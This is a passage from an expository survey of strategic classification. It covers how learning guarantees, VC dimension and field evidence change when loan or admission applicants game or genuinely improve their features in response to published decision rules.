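The construction uses decimal digits to give every rule its own accepted scores. Suppose applicant A has a true score of 1⅓, applicant B has a true score of 2⅓, and each can shift their score by up to ⅓ in either direction. A can then present any score from 1 to 1⅔, and B any score from 2 to 2⅔. There are four rules, one for each group the lender might want to approve. Each group has a decimal code, with a 1 in the first decimal place if the group includes A and a 1 in the second if it includes B. The group's rule accepts 1 plus the code if A is in the group, and 2 plus the code if B is.

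| Group to approve | Code | Scores the rule accepts | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | None | Refused | Refused |
| Only A | 0.1 | 1.1 | Approved | Refused |
| Only B | 0.01 | 2.01 | Refused | Approved |
| A and B | 0.11 | 1.11 and 2.11 | Approved | Approved |

The induced class shatters A and B, so its dimension is at least 2. The original class cannot shatter any two scores, because it would need one rule that accepts both and another that accepts only the first, and no score in the table appears under two rules.

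The same method works for any number of applicants with true scores of 1⅓, 2⅓, 3⅓ and so on. The rule for the first and third applicants has the code 0.101 and accepts the scores 1.101 and 3.101. If the class contains a rule for every finite group of applicants, its VC dimension is still 1, but its induced class has infinite VC dimension. At the lender's settings, 1,284 records are enough if applicants don't game the rule, but no number is enough if they do.

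This does not contradict the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, because each applicant can present infinitely many scores. If the lender rounds scores to two decimal places, each applicant can present only 66 other scores, and the theorem limits the dimension to 9. With three decimal places the limit is 13, and with four it is 16. The dimension is therefore infinite only if the rules can distinguish arbitrarily close scores.

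Filmus and colleagues also give a class of VC dimension 1 whose induced class has infinite VC dimension for every positive distance that people might be able to move. They build it by placing copies of a similar construction side by side on the line, at different scales and for different numbers of people.

An easy class can also become hard when moves are transitive, even though truthful rules are then sufficient. In another version of the example, people can present any score with the same whole-number part as their own. A class of VC dimension 1 still induces a class of infinite VC dimension, because a rule can accept a score in some of these unit intervals and none in others.

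Rules with hand-picked decimals look artificial, and Filmus and colleagues acknowledge this. They therefore give another example that a short formula describes. For each whole number a, one rule accepts every score of the form

y + (the fractional part of √2 · a · y),

where y is any whole number except zero. This puts one accepted score in each unit interval except the one from 0 to 1. Choosing a suitable a can put the accepted score near the middle of some chosen intervals and far from the middle of others. People at the midpoints who can move less than ½ then receive any desired pattern of decisions. The original class again has VC dimension 1, and the induced class again has infinite dimension. A short description of the rules is therefore not enough to keep a class learnable, and it matters which operations the description uses.

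### Rules and moves that a formula can describe

Filmus and colleagues prove that a class stays learnable if formulas built from arithmetic, exponentials and comparisons can describe both the rules and the moves. The formulas may use "and", "or", "not", "there exists" and "for all", with variables that range over the real numbers. A single formula must describe the whole class, with a fixed number p of parameters that select the rule. For example, the formula a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ ≥ a₃ describes half-planes with three parameters, and (x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² ≤ 1 describes moves from x to y of distance at most 1 in the plane.

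By the definition of an induced rule, rule a approves a person at x after gaming if

there exists y such that (x can move to y) and (rule a accepts y).

This is an *existential formula*, which is true when some value meets a condition, even if we don't know how to find it. It combines the formulas for the rule and the moves, and it adds no parameters because the lender does not choose y. The induced class therefore has the same kind of description as the original class, so any theorem that bounds the VC dimension of all classes with such descriptions applies to both.

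A theorem of this kind relies on *o-minimality*, which Wilkie proved in 1996 for formulas with arithmetic and exponentials. This property means that any set of real numbers such a formula defines is a finite collection of points and intervals, however many times "there exists" appears in the formula.

When the class has one parameter, a, o-minimality ensures that the values of a that lead to a given person's approval form a finite collection of points and intervals. It also gives a single number N that bounds the number of pieces for every person. The pieces for m people have at most 2Nm endpoints, which cut the line of possible parameters into at most 4Nm + 1 parts, counting the endpoints themselves. All m decisions are constant within each part, so the class produces at most 4Nm + 1 labelings. For p parameters, Filmus and colleagues use a theorem of Johnson and Laskowski (2010), which gives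 at most C·m^p labelings for some constant C. This bound is polynomial in m, so the VC dimension is finite.

The decimal class has no such N. Its parameter is the code, and the rule approves the third applicant when the third digit is 1. As the code increases, the first digit changes from 0 to 1 once, but later digits switch more and more often. The rules that approve x when sin(θx) is positive have infinite VC dimension for a similar reason. The theorem would fail if the sine function were added to the permitted operations, because formulas could then define the set of whole numbers, which is all the √2 example requires.

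The theorem covers polynomial rules, decision trees of limited depth with polynomial tests, and neural networks with a fixed architecture and the usual activation functions. People may move within a fixed distance by any of the usual measures, and their reach may also depend on their features. In Filmus and colleagues' example with half-planes, the second feature measures a person's resources, which determine how far that person can move. The class stays learnable even though reach differs between people, because one formula determines everyone's reach. No single formula of this kind can produce the polygons in Sundaram and colleagues' construction for every number of people.

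If the formulas use only polynomials, the induced VC dimension also has an explicit bound. Tarski proved that "there exists" can always be removed from such formulas. For example, with the lender's cut-off t, the statement "there exists a y with y ≤ x + 0.1 and y ≥ t" means x + 0.1 ≥ t. In general, the replacement may involve many more polynomials of higher degree, but their number and degree are bounded. Filmus and colleagues conclude that, for n features, the induced VC dimension is at most of order p²n log D, where D measures the number and degree of the polynomials in the original formulas.

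When a perfect rule exists, the number of records that ERM needs is of order

(p log(1/ε) + p²n log D + log(1/δ))/ε.

As ε becomes very small, the first term dominates. It depends on the number of parameters in the published rules, not on how people move. At realistic values of ε, the second term can be much larger. For a rule with 1,000 parameters and ten features, p²n is ten million, while the standard bound for a class without gaming grows only in proportion to p. With exponentials, the general theorem shows that the constant is finite but gives no value for it, because Wilkie's proof does not provide one. Filmus and colleagues obtain computable bounds for existential formulas but expect them to be far from the best possible.

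## When responding changes the true label

A school admits everyone who scores at least 60 on an entrance exam. Two students would have scored 55, but one buys a copy of the questions and the other studies for a month. Both now score 60, but only the one who studied is ready for the course. The strategic loss compares each decision with the label a person had before responding, so it counts both admissions as mistakes, even though admitting the student who studied was correct.

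*PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies the case in which every response really changes the person. Some classes then become easier to learn than in ordinary PAC learning, and others become impossible to learn.

### The improvement loss

The target f belongs to H, and the learner publishes a rule h after seeing labelled records from before anyone responded. As under gaming, people move only if h refuses them and they can reach an accepted value. Let R(x) be the set of values where a person who starts at x may end up. The two losses for that person are

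improvement loss: max over x′ in R(x) of 1[h(x′) ≠ f(x′)]

strategic loss: max over x′ in R(x) of 1[h(x′) ≠ f(x)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The only difference is that the improvement loss uses the true label at x′, where the person ends up, instead of the label at x.

The maximum has no effect on the strategic loss, because h makes the same decision at every value in R(x). It does affect the improvement loss. If a person can reach several accepted values and the true label is negative at one of them, the loss is computed as if the person moves there. Attias and colleagues defend this worst case on the grounds that the learner may not know how people choose, and that a value with a negative label may take less effort to reach. A response can even make a qualified person unqualified. In their example, the true label depends on endurance but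 the rule measures strength, so athletes who train to satisfy the rule lose endurance.

### Cut-offs with no error at all

Suppose again that scores are uniform on [0, 1], the true cut-off is 0.6 and applicants can add up to 0.1 to their scores. This time they do it by paying off debts, and anyone who reaches 0.6 will repay.

| Published cut-off | Error if nobody responds | Error if everyone games | Error if everyone improves |
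|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 15% | 5% | 5% |

When applicants improve, every cut-off from 0.6 to 0.7 has zero error, because everyone who reaches it will repay and everyone who would have repaid anyway can reach it. With a cut-off of 0.55, the lender accepts the applicants between 0.55 and 0.6, who default. Those between 0.45 and 0.55 raise their scores to the cut-off and, in the worst case, stop before 0.6, which brings the error to 15%. If they all improved as much as they could, those above 0.5 would reach 0.6 and the error would be 10%. A cut-off slightly above 0.6 therefore causes no error, while one of 0.59 has a worst-case error of 11%.

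In ordinary PAC learning, no finite sample can guarantee zero error here, because the lender would have to match the true cut-off exactly, and it could be anywhere between the highest score among defaulters and the lowest score among people who repaid. When applicants improve, the lender only has to publish a cut-off at most 0.1 above the true one. The lowest score among people who repaid meets this condition if at least one record falls between 0.6 and 0.7. With 44 records, that happens with probability above 99%, and the error is then zero.

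The number of records still depends on the distribution. If only 0.1% of applicants score between 0.6 and 0.7, the lender needs 4,603 records to be 99% sure of seeing at least one of them.

Cut-offs with zero error can still treat applicants differently. With a cut-off of 0.6, applicants between 0.5 and 0.6 pay off debts, get loans and repay them, so half of all applicants receive loans. Those applicants can't reach a cut-off of 0.7, so only 40% of all applicants receive loans. Attias and colleagues define a separate loss, the share of people who could have become qualified but have no way of being accepted under the published rule. This loss is 0% at 0.6 and 10% at 0.7.

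The higher cut-off's one advantage is that its error is also zero if everyone games. A lender that can't tell whether applicants pay off their debts or hide them can publish a cut-off of 0.7 and make no mistakes either way, but it shuts out the tenth of applicants who might have improved.

### The VC dimension no longer decides

Attias and colleagues prove that, when people improve, a finite VC dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for learnability.

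Finite VC dimension isn't necessary for learning, because any class H can be learned if everyone can reach every feature value. The learner draws ln(1/δ)/ε records, which is 93 at the lender's settings. If someone in the sample repaid, the learner accepts only that person's feature value. Everyone then moves to that value and becomes a good borrower, so the error is zero. If nobody in the sample repaid, the learner refuses everyone. The error then exceeds 5% only if more than 5% of applicants are good borrowers, and in that case the probability of drawing a sample in which nobody repaid is below 1%.

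The example showing that finite VC dimension is not sufficient uses unions of two intervals, which have VC dimension 4. Scores are uniform on [0, 1]. People with scores between 1/4 and 3/4 cannot change them, and everyone else can move to any score. The target accepts all scores between 1/4 and 3/4 except one, b, which is chosen at random. The sample almost certainly does not contain b, so the learner has no information about where b is.

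- If the learner's rule accepts scores with a total probability of at most 1/4, it refuses at least half of the good borrowers in the middle. They cannot move, so the error is at least 1/4.
- If the rule accepts more than that, then with probability at least 1/2 it accepts some score at which people default, either b or a score outside the middle. In the worst case, everyone from outside the middle ends up at such a score, and the error is at least 1/2.

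The expected error is therefore at least 1/4, however many records the learner has. If nobody could move, accepting b by mistake would be harmless, because a single score has probability zero, but here half the population can move to b. The result relies heavily on the worst-case choice, since people who picked an accepted score at random would almost never land on b.

The strategic VC dimension of this example is also 4, because any rule that accepts some score accepts everyone from outside the middle. So a finite strategic VC dimension does not guarantee learnability with improvements either. But learnability under gaming is a weaker guarantee here, because no rule has a strategic loss below 1/2 and the learner only has to get close to 1/2. Under improvement, the target makes no mistakes, and no learner has an expected loss within 1/4 of the target's.

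The learner has difficulty because it must publish one rule for everybody. *Online Learning with Improving Agents* (Ashkezari and Ben-David, 2026) lets the learner see each person's features before it publishes a rule for that round. The learner can then make its ordinary prediction for those features and refuse all others, so the person cannot get a better prediction by changing their features. In that setting, the possibility of improvement never increases the number of mistakes the best learner makes.

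### The smallest rule that fits

A class is *intersection-closed* if, for any finite set of people, the overlap of all the rules that accept everyone in the set is also a rule in the class. Cut-offs have this property, since the people who pass both 0.6 and 0.65 are those who pass 0.65. Intervals, rectangles and the lists of either-or conditions from the example of improper learning also have it. Half-planes do not, because two of them can overlap in a wedge. Unions of two intervals do not either, because two such unions can overlap in three separate intervals.

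For an intersection-closed class, the *closure algorithm* returns the smallest rule that accepts every positive example in the sample. For cut-offs, it sets the cut-off at the lowest score among people who repaid. For rectangles, it is the learner for "medium build". The target also accepts every positive example, so the smallest rule lies inside the target and never accepts anyone wrongly. In 1984, Valiant required this of every learner.

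Attias and colleagues prove that this algorithm learns any intersection-closed class of VC dimension d from a number of records of order

(d + log(1/δ))/ε,

whatever moves people can make. Everyone whom the rule accepts without a move is truly positive, and so is everyone who moves to an accepted value. The only possible mistakes are good borrowers whom the rule refuses and who cannot reach an accepted value. The rule would have misjudged these people even if nobody could move, so the ordinary PAC bound already limits them to a fraction ε. The learner does not need to know who can move where, whereas strategic ERM needs the possible moves of everyone in its sample.

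Caution works because wrongly refusing someone has different consequences from wrongly accepting them. A good borrower whom the rule refuses may be able to move to a value it accepts. But if the rule accepts a value at which people default, others who would have stayed where they were move to it.

Without intersection-closure, a proper learner may have no cautious rule to choose. Suppose the class contains only two rules, "accept everyone with a reference" and "accept everyone with a savings statement". Half of the applicants have both documents and repay, and half have neither and default. Both rules fit every possible sample. If those with neither document can obtain either one, they will obtain the one the lender asks for. If the target is the other rule, they still default, and the lender errs on half of all applicants. An improper learner can avoid this by asking for both documents.

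*Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* determines exactly which classes a proper learner can learn for every distribution and every set of possible moves. The class must have finite VC dimension, and whenever some rule in the class fits a sample containing a defaulter, the class must contain a smallest rule that fits that sample. The second condition does not apply to samples without a defaulter, because they suggest that nearly everyone repays. Any rule that fits such a sample probably accepts nearly everyone, and the people it accepts do not move.

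This condition is slightly weaker than the one for learning with no wrong acceptances. For example, suppose there are three profiles and three rules, each of which refuses a different profile. After one repayment, two rules still fit, and neither is smaller than the other. After one default, only one rule remains. The class is therefore learnable with improvements, although a proper learner cannot rule out wrong acceptances.

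### Accepting only what the sample has shown

An even more cautious learner accepts only the exact feature values at which someone in the sample repaid. In ordinary PAC learning this would be a poor rule, because it refuses every good borrower with a new feature value. When people can improve, those borrowers can still be accepted if they are close enough to an accepted value to move to it.

Attias and colleagues analyse this learner on a graph whose n nodes are feature values and whose edges are possible moves, in both directions. The class contains every labeling, and applicants are spread evenly over the nodes. If every positive node has at least k positive neighbours, a number of records of order

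n(log n + log(1/δ))/(k + 1)

is enough for zero error. Each record has a probability of at least (k + 1)/n of being a given positive node or one of its positive neighbours, and a union bound covers all the nodes.

With 1,000 whole-number scores, a true cut-off of 600 and moves of up to 100 points either way, k is 100, and 114 records are enough for zero error with 99% confidence. Without improvement, the finite-class bound for all 2^1,000 rules was 13,956 records, which guaranteed only an error of at most 5%. But the 114 records do not ensure that everyone who could improve has a way to do so. The bound for that is 11,513 records, because an applicant with 500 points can become a good borrower only by reaching exactly 600, so the lender must have seen someone with that score.

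*Conservative classifiers* extends this learner to continuous features. It assumes that people can move a distance r in any direction and that a limited number of small balls, each with a reasonable share of the population, cover nearly all the good borrowers. Any class is then learnable, even one with infinite VC dimension. But with many features, each ball contains very few people. For ten features spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and r = 0.1, the bound on the sample size exceeds ten billion records.

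Linear rules need far fewer records. Attias and colleagues consider half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin. People are spread evenly over a sphere and can move by an angle of up to r. The learner accepts a person only if every half-space that fits the sample does. With n features, (n + log(1/δ))/r records are enough for zero error, ignoring logarithmic factors.

These results assume that the learner sees correct labels. *Conservative classifiers* also allows noisy ones, as when an unprepared student passes because the exam happened to cover the few topics they had read. Each label is wrong with probability at most ν < 1/2, and the learner doesn't know which ones are wrong. For half-spaces under similar conditions, the learner can reach exactly the error the noise makes unavoidable, while ordinary PAC learning only gets within ε of it. To do so, it needs to know the reach r,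 which determines how cautious it has to be. If every label is equally likely to be wrong, the number of records it needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ν), so a noise rate of 40% multiplies that number by five.

### Experiments with cautious classifiers

Attias and colleagues tested cautious classifiers on census records (predicting income above $50,000), Open University students, law students and a synthetic dataset. They first fitted a decision tree to each whole dataset until it classified nearly every record correctly, and used the tree as the target f. They then trained a small neural network on 70% of the records. People in the remaining 30% whom the network rejected could change certain features, each by at most a budget r, to be accepted. The tree's output on the changed features was then taken as the person's true label.

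| Dataset | Training and test records | Network's accuracy before anyone moves | Tree's accuracy on records left out of its training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 21,113 and 9,049 | 84.1% | 80.5% |
| Open University | 15,093 and 6,469 | 67.8% | 59.5% |
| Law school | 14,558 and 6,240 | 90.1% | 84.3% |
| Synthetic | 1,561 and 669 | 99.4% | 99.5% |

Networks trained with a heavier penalty for wrong acceptances started with more errors, mostly wrong refusals. Their errors fell steeply as the budget rose to about 2, and reached zero on the synthetic data. With the standard penalty, new wrong acceptances largely cancelled the gains from people who truly improved. Raising the predicted probability required for acceptance from 0.5 to 0.9 helped less than changing the penalty.

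The last column of the table limits what we can conclude about real people from these results. The tree has to label altered profiles that are not in the data, and it correctly labeled only 59.5% of the held-out Open University records. The changeable features in the census data include a survey weight, which nobody can improve. The pattern was similar when Attias and colleagues replaced the tree with other models, so it does not depend on one tree. But the experiments show only that caution helps when a fitted model determines the labels. Nobody observed whether people who made such changes would earn more or pass their courses.

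Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, ran similar experiments in which people could game some features and improve others. Naggita scored each classifier by correct acceptances minus wrong ones, as a share of all people. On the synthetic data, two cautious networks reached zero error, but one scored about 90% and the other 100%. The lower-scoring network refused some people who could have improved, as the lender does when it publishes 0.7 instead of 0.6. On the census data, a very heavy penalty reduced errors faster but lowered the score.

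### When improvement only raises the odds

In the cut-off example, an applicant who reaches 0.6 is certain to repay. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* instead gives a person with features x a probability η(x) of repaying, and η(x) never falls as a weighted sum of the features rises. A person who changes their features from x to x′ repays with probability η(x′).

Suppose the probability of repaying equals the score, so an applicant who moves from 0.5 to 0.6 becomes 60% likely to repay instead of 50%. Then no cut-off has zero error. With uniform scores and a reach of 0.1, the best cut-off is 0.5 if nobody responds and 0.6 if applicants game the rule. If applicants improve instead, the 0.5 cut-off misclassifies 25.5% of them and the 0.6 cut-off misclassifies 24.5%. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the best linear rule against gaming never does worse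 under improvement than the best linear rule that ignores responses. A lender that cannot estimate how much applicants improve is therefore safer preparing for gaming than ignoring responses.

The learner in this model is given features and labels from before anyone responded, along with the cost of each change. It has no data on whether people repay after they respond, so it predicts this using an estimate of η from the old records. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest error in this estimate over all the profiles that people can present, including those that are rare in the old records.

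Even a perfect estimate from old records can mislead if a feature correlates with repayment without causing it. People with savings accounts may repay more often because they are careful with money. Opening an account does not make a careless applicant careful, so a response modeled as improvement would be gaming. In this example, the results of Attias and colleagues would require that anyone who acquires a good borrower's features becomes a good borrower.

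The paper's training method had the lowest improvement error on four of the five datasets tested. On American income data it erred on 6.4% of people, compared with 19.5% for a method that anticipates only gaming, 36.1% for the method of Attias and colleagues and 40.6% for an ordinary linear classifier. The comparison favours the new method because the simulated responses follow the model of improvement that it assumes. On the law school data, the method that anticipates only gaming erred on 30.1% of people and the ordinary classifier on 5.3%. Anticipating gaming is therefore not always safer in practice. This does not contradict the theorem, which compares the best possible rules rather than the ones that training finds.

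## When the learner does not know how people will respond

To run ERM on the strategic loss, a lender has to work out which people in its sample each rule would have approved. This requires knowing every value each person could have presented, but the lender usually sees only one. Suppose the lender asks for certificate P, and an applicant who had no certificate obtains it. The lender learns that this applicant can get P but not whether they could also have got Q, so it can't tell whether a rule that accepts only Q would have approved them. Seeing more applicants doesn't resolve this as long as the lender keeps asking for P.

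### Choosing from a list of candidate graphs

Cohen and colleagues assume that the lender has a finite list of N candidate manipulation graphs that includes the true one, and that nobody can present more than k values besides their own. They also assume at first that some rule in the class makes no mistakes once people respond. During training, the lender sees each applicant's original features x and then publishes a rule for that applicant alone, which accepts every value except x. If the applicant picks one of the available moves at random, the lender sees one random arrow from x in the true graph.

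An observed arrow rules out every candidate graph that lacks it. Suppose k is 10 and a candidate omits at least one true arrow for more than 5% of applicants. Each observation then has at least a 0.05/10, or 0.5%, chance of revealing a missing arrow. By the argument for finite classes, 2,303 observations are enough to rule out all such graphs on a list of 1,000, with 99% confidence. This is about ten times the 231 records the lender needed for 1,000 cut-offs, because the lender sees only one of an applicant's ten arrows.

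Observed arrows never rule out a graph that has too many. A graph in which everybody can obtain every certificate is consistent with any data, and a lender who believed in that graph would expect any rule that accepts a certificate to approve everyone. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider every pair of a graph and a rule that fits the sample, and choose the pair whose graph has the fewest arrows for the sampled applicants. The true graph also fits, so the chosen graph has no more arrows for these applicants than the true one. If the true graph has ten arrows per applicant on average and the chosen graph includes 9.9 of them, the chosen graph has at most 0.1 false arrows per applicant on average.

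The error in use is at most the share of applicants whose moves the chosen graph gets wrong, plus the strategic loss that the rule would have if that graph were true. Leaving out factors of log(1/ε), both are small once the number of records is of order

(d log(kd) + k log(N/δ))/ε,

where d is the VC dimension of the original class. The proof relies on applicants choosing at random. Someone who always obtains the cheapest certificate would never reveal the others.

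The guarantee is much weaker if the true graph may be missing from the list. No candidate may then fit the data, so the lender gives each one a score: twice the share of observed moves that the graph lacks, plus the average number of moves it allows divided by k. It picks the graph with the lowest score and runs strategic ERM as if that graph were true. Let Δ be the share of applicants whose moves the best candidate gets wrong. Cohen and colleagues prove that the error in use is at most

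OPT + 6kΔ + ε,

where OPT is the lowest strategic loss in the class. With ten moves per person and a candidate that is wrong about only 1% of applicants, the middle term is 60 percentage points. If someone told the lender which candidate was best, it would be two points.

The factor k arises because very different graphs can have the same score. One graph might omit one of the ten moves for every applicant, while another omits all ten moves for a tenth of applicants. Both graphs miss a tenth of the observed moves and have an average of nine moves per applicant, but the first is wrong about every applicant and the second is wrong about only a tenth of them.

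Some wrong arrows do no harm, because no rule in the class gives anyone a reason to use them. *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* therefore compares two graphs by finding, for each rule, the share of applicants who are refused but could reach approval in only one of the graphs. The distance between the graphs is the largest such share. If scores are uniform and the lender assumes a reach of 0.1 when the true reach is 0.05, the distance for cut-offs is 5%. The paper shows that a lender can learn a graph close to the true one by this measure if it sees every move available to each person in a sample, though few lenders could obtain that information.

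### Approving everyone to see the true features

Cohen and colleagues' method also requires the lender to see original features. A lender that sees only altered features can recover the originals by approving everyone for a while, as described earlier, and the loans also show who repays. If the lender knows the possible moves, it then needs no more records than if it had seen the original features from the start.

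PAC theory counts only the errors of the final rule, so it leaves out losses during this period, which can be expensive for a real lender. In the example with uniform scores and a true cut-off of 0.6, 60% of all applicants default, so about 139 of 231 loans would go bad. If the lender instead published a cut-off of 0.6 and applicants gamed it, one loan in five would go bad. Refusing everyone would reveal true features just as well and avoid all defaults, but the lender would never find out who would have repaid.

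An accept-everyone period can also produce the wrong records. People who would never have applied under a cut-off may apply when they hear that the lender approves everybody, so the sample no longer comes from the usual pool. Others may still polish their applications because they expect the lender to keep them on file. A university with 500 places can't use the method because it can't admit every applicant.

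### Estimating moves from later applications

A university that changes its admission criteria each year waits several years to learn which students graduate, but it receives new applications every year. Lechner, Urner and Ben-David (2023), in *Strategic Classification with Unknown User Manipulations*, use such applications to estimate what changes people can make. The learner starts with one labelled sample collected before anyone responded. In each later round, it publishes a rule and receives unlabelled applications that people have altered in response to it.

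Suppose a lender's old records show scores spread evenly, and after it publishes a cut-off of 0.7, nobody scores between 0.6 and 0.7. The people who would have scored in that range must have been able to raise their scores to 0.7. Others still score just below 0.6, so applicants can't add much more than 0.1. The lender can work this out without seeing anyone's score both before and after a change. It needs the old records, though, because a gap could also mean that nobody ever had those scores.

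Lechner and colleagues extend this beyond cut-offs by assuming that the candidate graphs are nested, so that each one contains all the moves of the one before. The assumption suits a lender that knows what each change costs but not how much applicants value approval, since a higher value adds moves and removes none. It doesn't suit a lender that is unsure whether applicants can obtain P or Q.

The method searches the nested graphs by repeated halving:

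1. Using the old records, the learner picks about 1/ε candidates, spaced so that the lowest achievable loss rises by ε from one to the next.
2. It publishes the best rule for the middle candidate.
3. If more people move than that candidate predicts, it discards the candidate and all smaller ones.
4. If not, it discards the larger ones, even though the true graph may be among them. The published rule is doing as well as predicted, and no rule could do much better under a larger graph.
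5. It repeats the process with the remaining candidates.

With ε = 0.05 there are about 20 candidates, so the search takes about five rounds, or five years for the university. If some rule in the class has zero loss under the true graph, the learner needs no altered applications. It can choose a rule that fits the old records under the largest graph that allows a perfect fit.

Step 4 works because Lechner and colleagues replace the strategic loss with the one from *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*. That loss also counts an error for anyone who has to move to be accepted, whatever their true label, so extra moves can never help the learner. But in the lending example, every cut-off from 0.6 to 0.7 has a loss of 10%, because a tenth of applicants always move to reach it. The learner therefore has no reason to prefer 0.7, which makes no wrong decisions in use, to 0.6, which gets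 10% of decisions wrong. A lender that cares only about wrong decisions could still estimate the reach from the gap and then use ordinary strategic ERM.

Lechner and colleagues assume that everyone who can reach an accepted value moves to one, though not necessarily by the smallest move, so an applicant who needs 0.7 may present 0.8. Their algorithm depends heavily on this assumption. If a single applicant stays at 0.69 when the cut-off is 0.7, the algorithm rules out every candidate reach of 0.01 or more.

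### Objections to perfect best response

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) criticizes the usual model, in which a fully informed applicant weighs the benefit of approval against its cost. If people behaved this way, their scores would pile up at the cut-off and leave a gap just below it, as in the lending example. This jump remains even if applicants have different costs or make slightly imperfect choices.

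Jagadeesan and colleagues cite three cases in which people had good reason to respond to a cut-off:

- **Credit scores.** American lenders commonly required a score of 620 for prime-rate loans, on a scale from 300 to 850. Data from 2003 show no jump there.
- **Restaurant ratings.** Yelp rounds ratings to the nearest half star, so a restaurant just below a rounding point could gain a lot from a few fake reviews. An earlier study found no significant jump at these points.
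- **School exams.** Scores on New York's exit exams did jump at the pass marks, but teachers caused this by raising marks while grading. After reforms to grading in 2012, the jumps disappeared.

The exam case is the most informative because it shows that a jump appears when the people responding know the rule and control the score. The credit data are harder to interpret because lenders also look at other information and use different cut-offs. A smooth distribution could also mean that few people tried to change their scores.

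The missing pile-up does not by itself undermine strategic ERM. If an applicant presents 0.75 when 0.7 is enough, the lender makes the same decision. Strategic ERM's predictions are wrong only when people who could have gained approval don't try or aim too low.

Even a few people who do not respond can change the outcome of the game between lender and applicants. In the lending example, every cut-off from 0.65 to 0.7 was a Nash equilibrium when everybody responded. Suppose instead that one applicant in ten never moves. At any of those cut-offs, some good borrowers remain between 0.6 and the cut-off, so the lender would gain by lowering it to 0.6. At 0.6, defaulters gather exactly on the cut-off, so the lender would gain by raising it slightly, and no equilibrium is left. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that stable rules generally disappear in this way when any positive fraction of people,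 chosen at random, does not respond.

They also show that assuming perfect response harms applicants. Among a broad class of models in which nobody spends more on a change than approval is worth, the optimal rule under perfect response imposes the largest social burden.

As an alternative, they propose *noisy response*, in which each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Suppose half of the applicants believe the cut-off is 0.05 lower than it is, and the other half believe it is 0.05 higher. If the lender prepares for perfect response and publishes 0.7, applicants in the first half aim for 0.65, so the lender approves them only if their true score is already at least 0.7. Those in the second half aim for 0.75, which they can reach from 0.65. The lender wrongly refuses a tenth of the first half and a twentieth of the second, an error of 7.5%. A cut-off of 0.6 would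 reduce the error to 2.5%, a third as much and the lowest possible.

With smoothly varying noise, the pile-up at the cut-off disappears and stable rules exist again. The model's inputs are the amount of noise and the money or effort each change takes. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that a lender could estimate both by studying individuals before it deploys any rule.

### Measuring responses in Kenya

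In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured such costs in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many Kenyan lenders offer small loans through apps that judge applicants by how they use their phones. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to what it predicted about them, such as whether they had a high income.

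The experiment had three kinds of week. In control weeks, payment did not depend on phone use. In other weeks, the app rewarded one randomly chosen behaviour, for example with 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. In the final weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings "if the app guesses you are a high-income earner", or for a similar prediction. Some participants, chosen at random, saw the formula behind the prediction and an earnings calculator, while others saw only the goal.

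The single-behaviour weeks provided the cost estimates. The model assumes that changing a behaviour by a costs ca²/2. If a rule pays β per unit, a participant gains most from a change of β/c. The estimate of c was 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for outgoing calls, in cents per squared action, so texts were much easier to manipulate. Responses grew roughly in proportion to the reward, as the model implies, although people responded less to penalties than to payments.

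Participants also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. The researchers estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. The data supported using a single factor for each person across all behaviours. For yes-or-no decisions, finding every change easier has the same effect as valuing approval more. Sundaram and colleagues' bound for linear rules therefore still applies if their other conditions hold, but the learner would need each sampled person's factor. Most of the variation in this factor came from characteristics the researchers did not observe.

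### Comparing an ordinary and a robust rule

Björkegren and colleagues compared two linear rules for each prediction. They fitted the ordinary rule to behaviour from control weeks with LASSO, a standard regression method that keeps only a few features. For income, this rule added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call, subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.065 cents for each text received. They fitted the robust rule to the behaviour they expected after people responded. For income, the robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.107 cents and replaced texts received with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

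The table gives the root mean squared error between what the app paid participants and what it should have paid them given their true characteristics. The figures pool all the predictions.

| Situation | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in control weeks | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| In use, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Model's forecast for formula shown | $7.78 | $4.02 |

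The ordinary rule was slightly better on the control data, and a test on held-back control records would have favoured it. Once participants saw the formula, the robust rule was clearly better. The ordinary rule's error was then 23% higher than it had been with the formula hidden, while the robust rule's error was 9.3% higher than that same baseline.

The last row tests the response model. The model predicted the robust rule's error well but greatly overestimated the damage to the ordinary rule, which means participants exploited the ordinary rule much less than fully informed, cost-minimizing people would have. A robust rule was still worth having, which suggests that a rough model of responses can improve decisions even when it exaggerates what people will do.

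Many participants also guessed wrong when they did not see the formula. In 61% of the estimated effects, behaviour moved in the opposite direction to the one the rule rewarded. For example, people trying to look like high earners tended to send more texts, which lowered their predicted income. When participants saw the formula, 26% of the effects were still in the wrong direction. Many of these estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Effects that were significantly in the wrong direction made up 21.1% of the estimates with the formula hidden and 3.5% with it shown. The usual model does not allow for people who put effort into changes that make their own result worse.

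Some features of the experiment limit what it implies for lending. Payments rose smoothly with the prediction, so there was no cut-off at which people could cluster. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. Participants faced each challenge for a week at a time, whereas borrowers have longer to learn. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report of a fraudster who studied a digital lender's approvals for several months with 30 SIM cards, worked out its algorithm and took $30,000 in a day.

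### Evidence from social programmes

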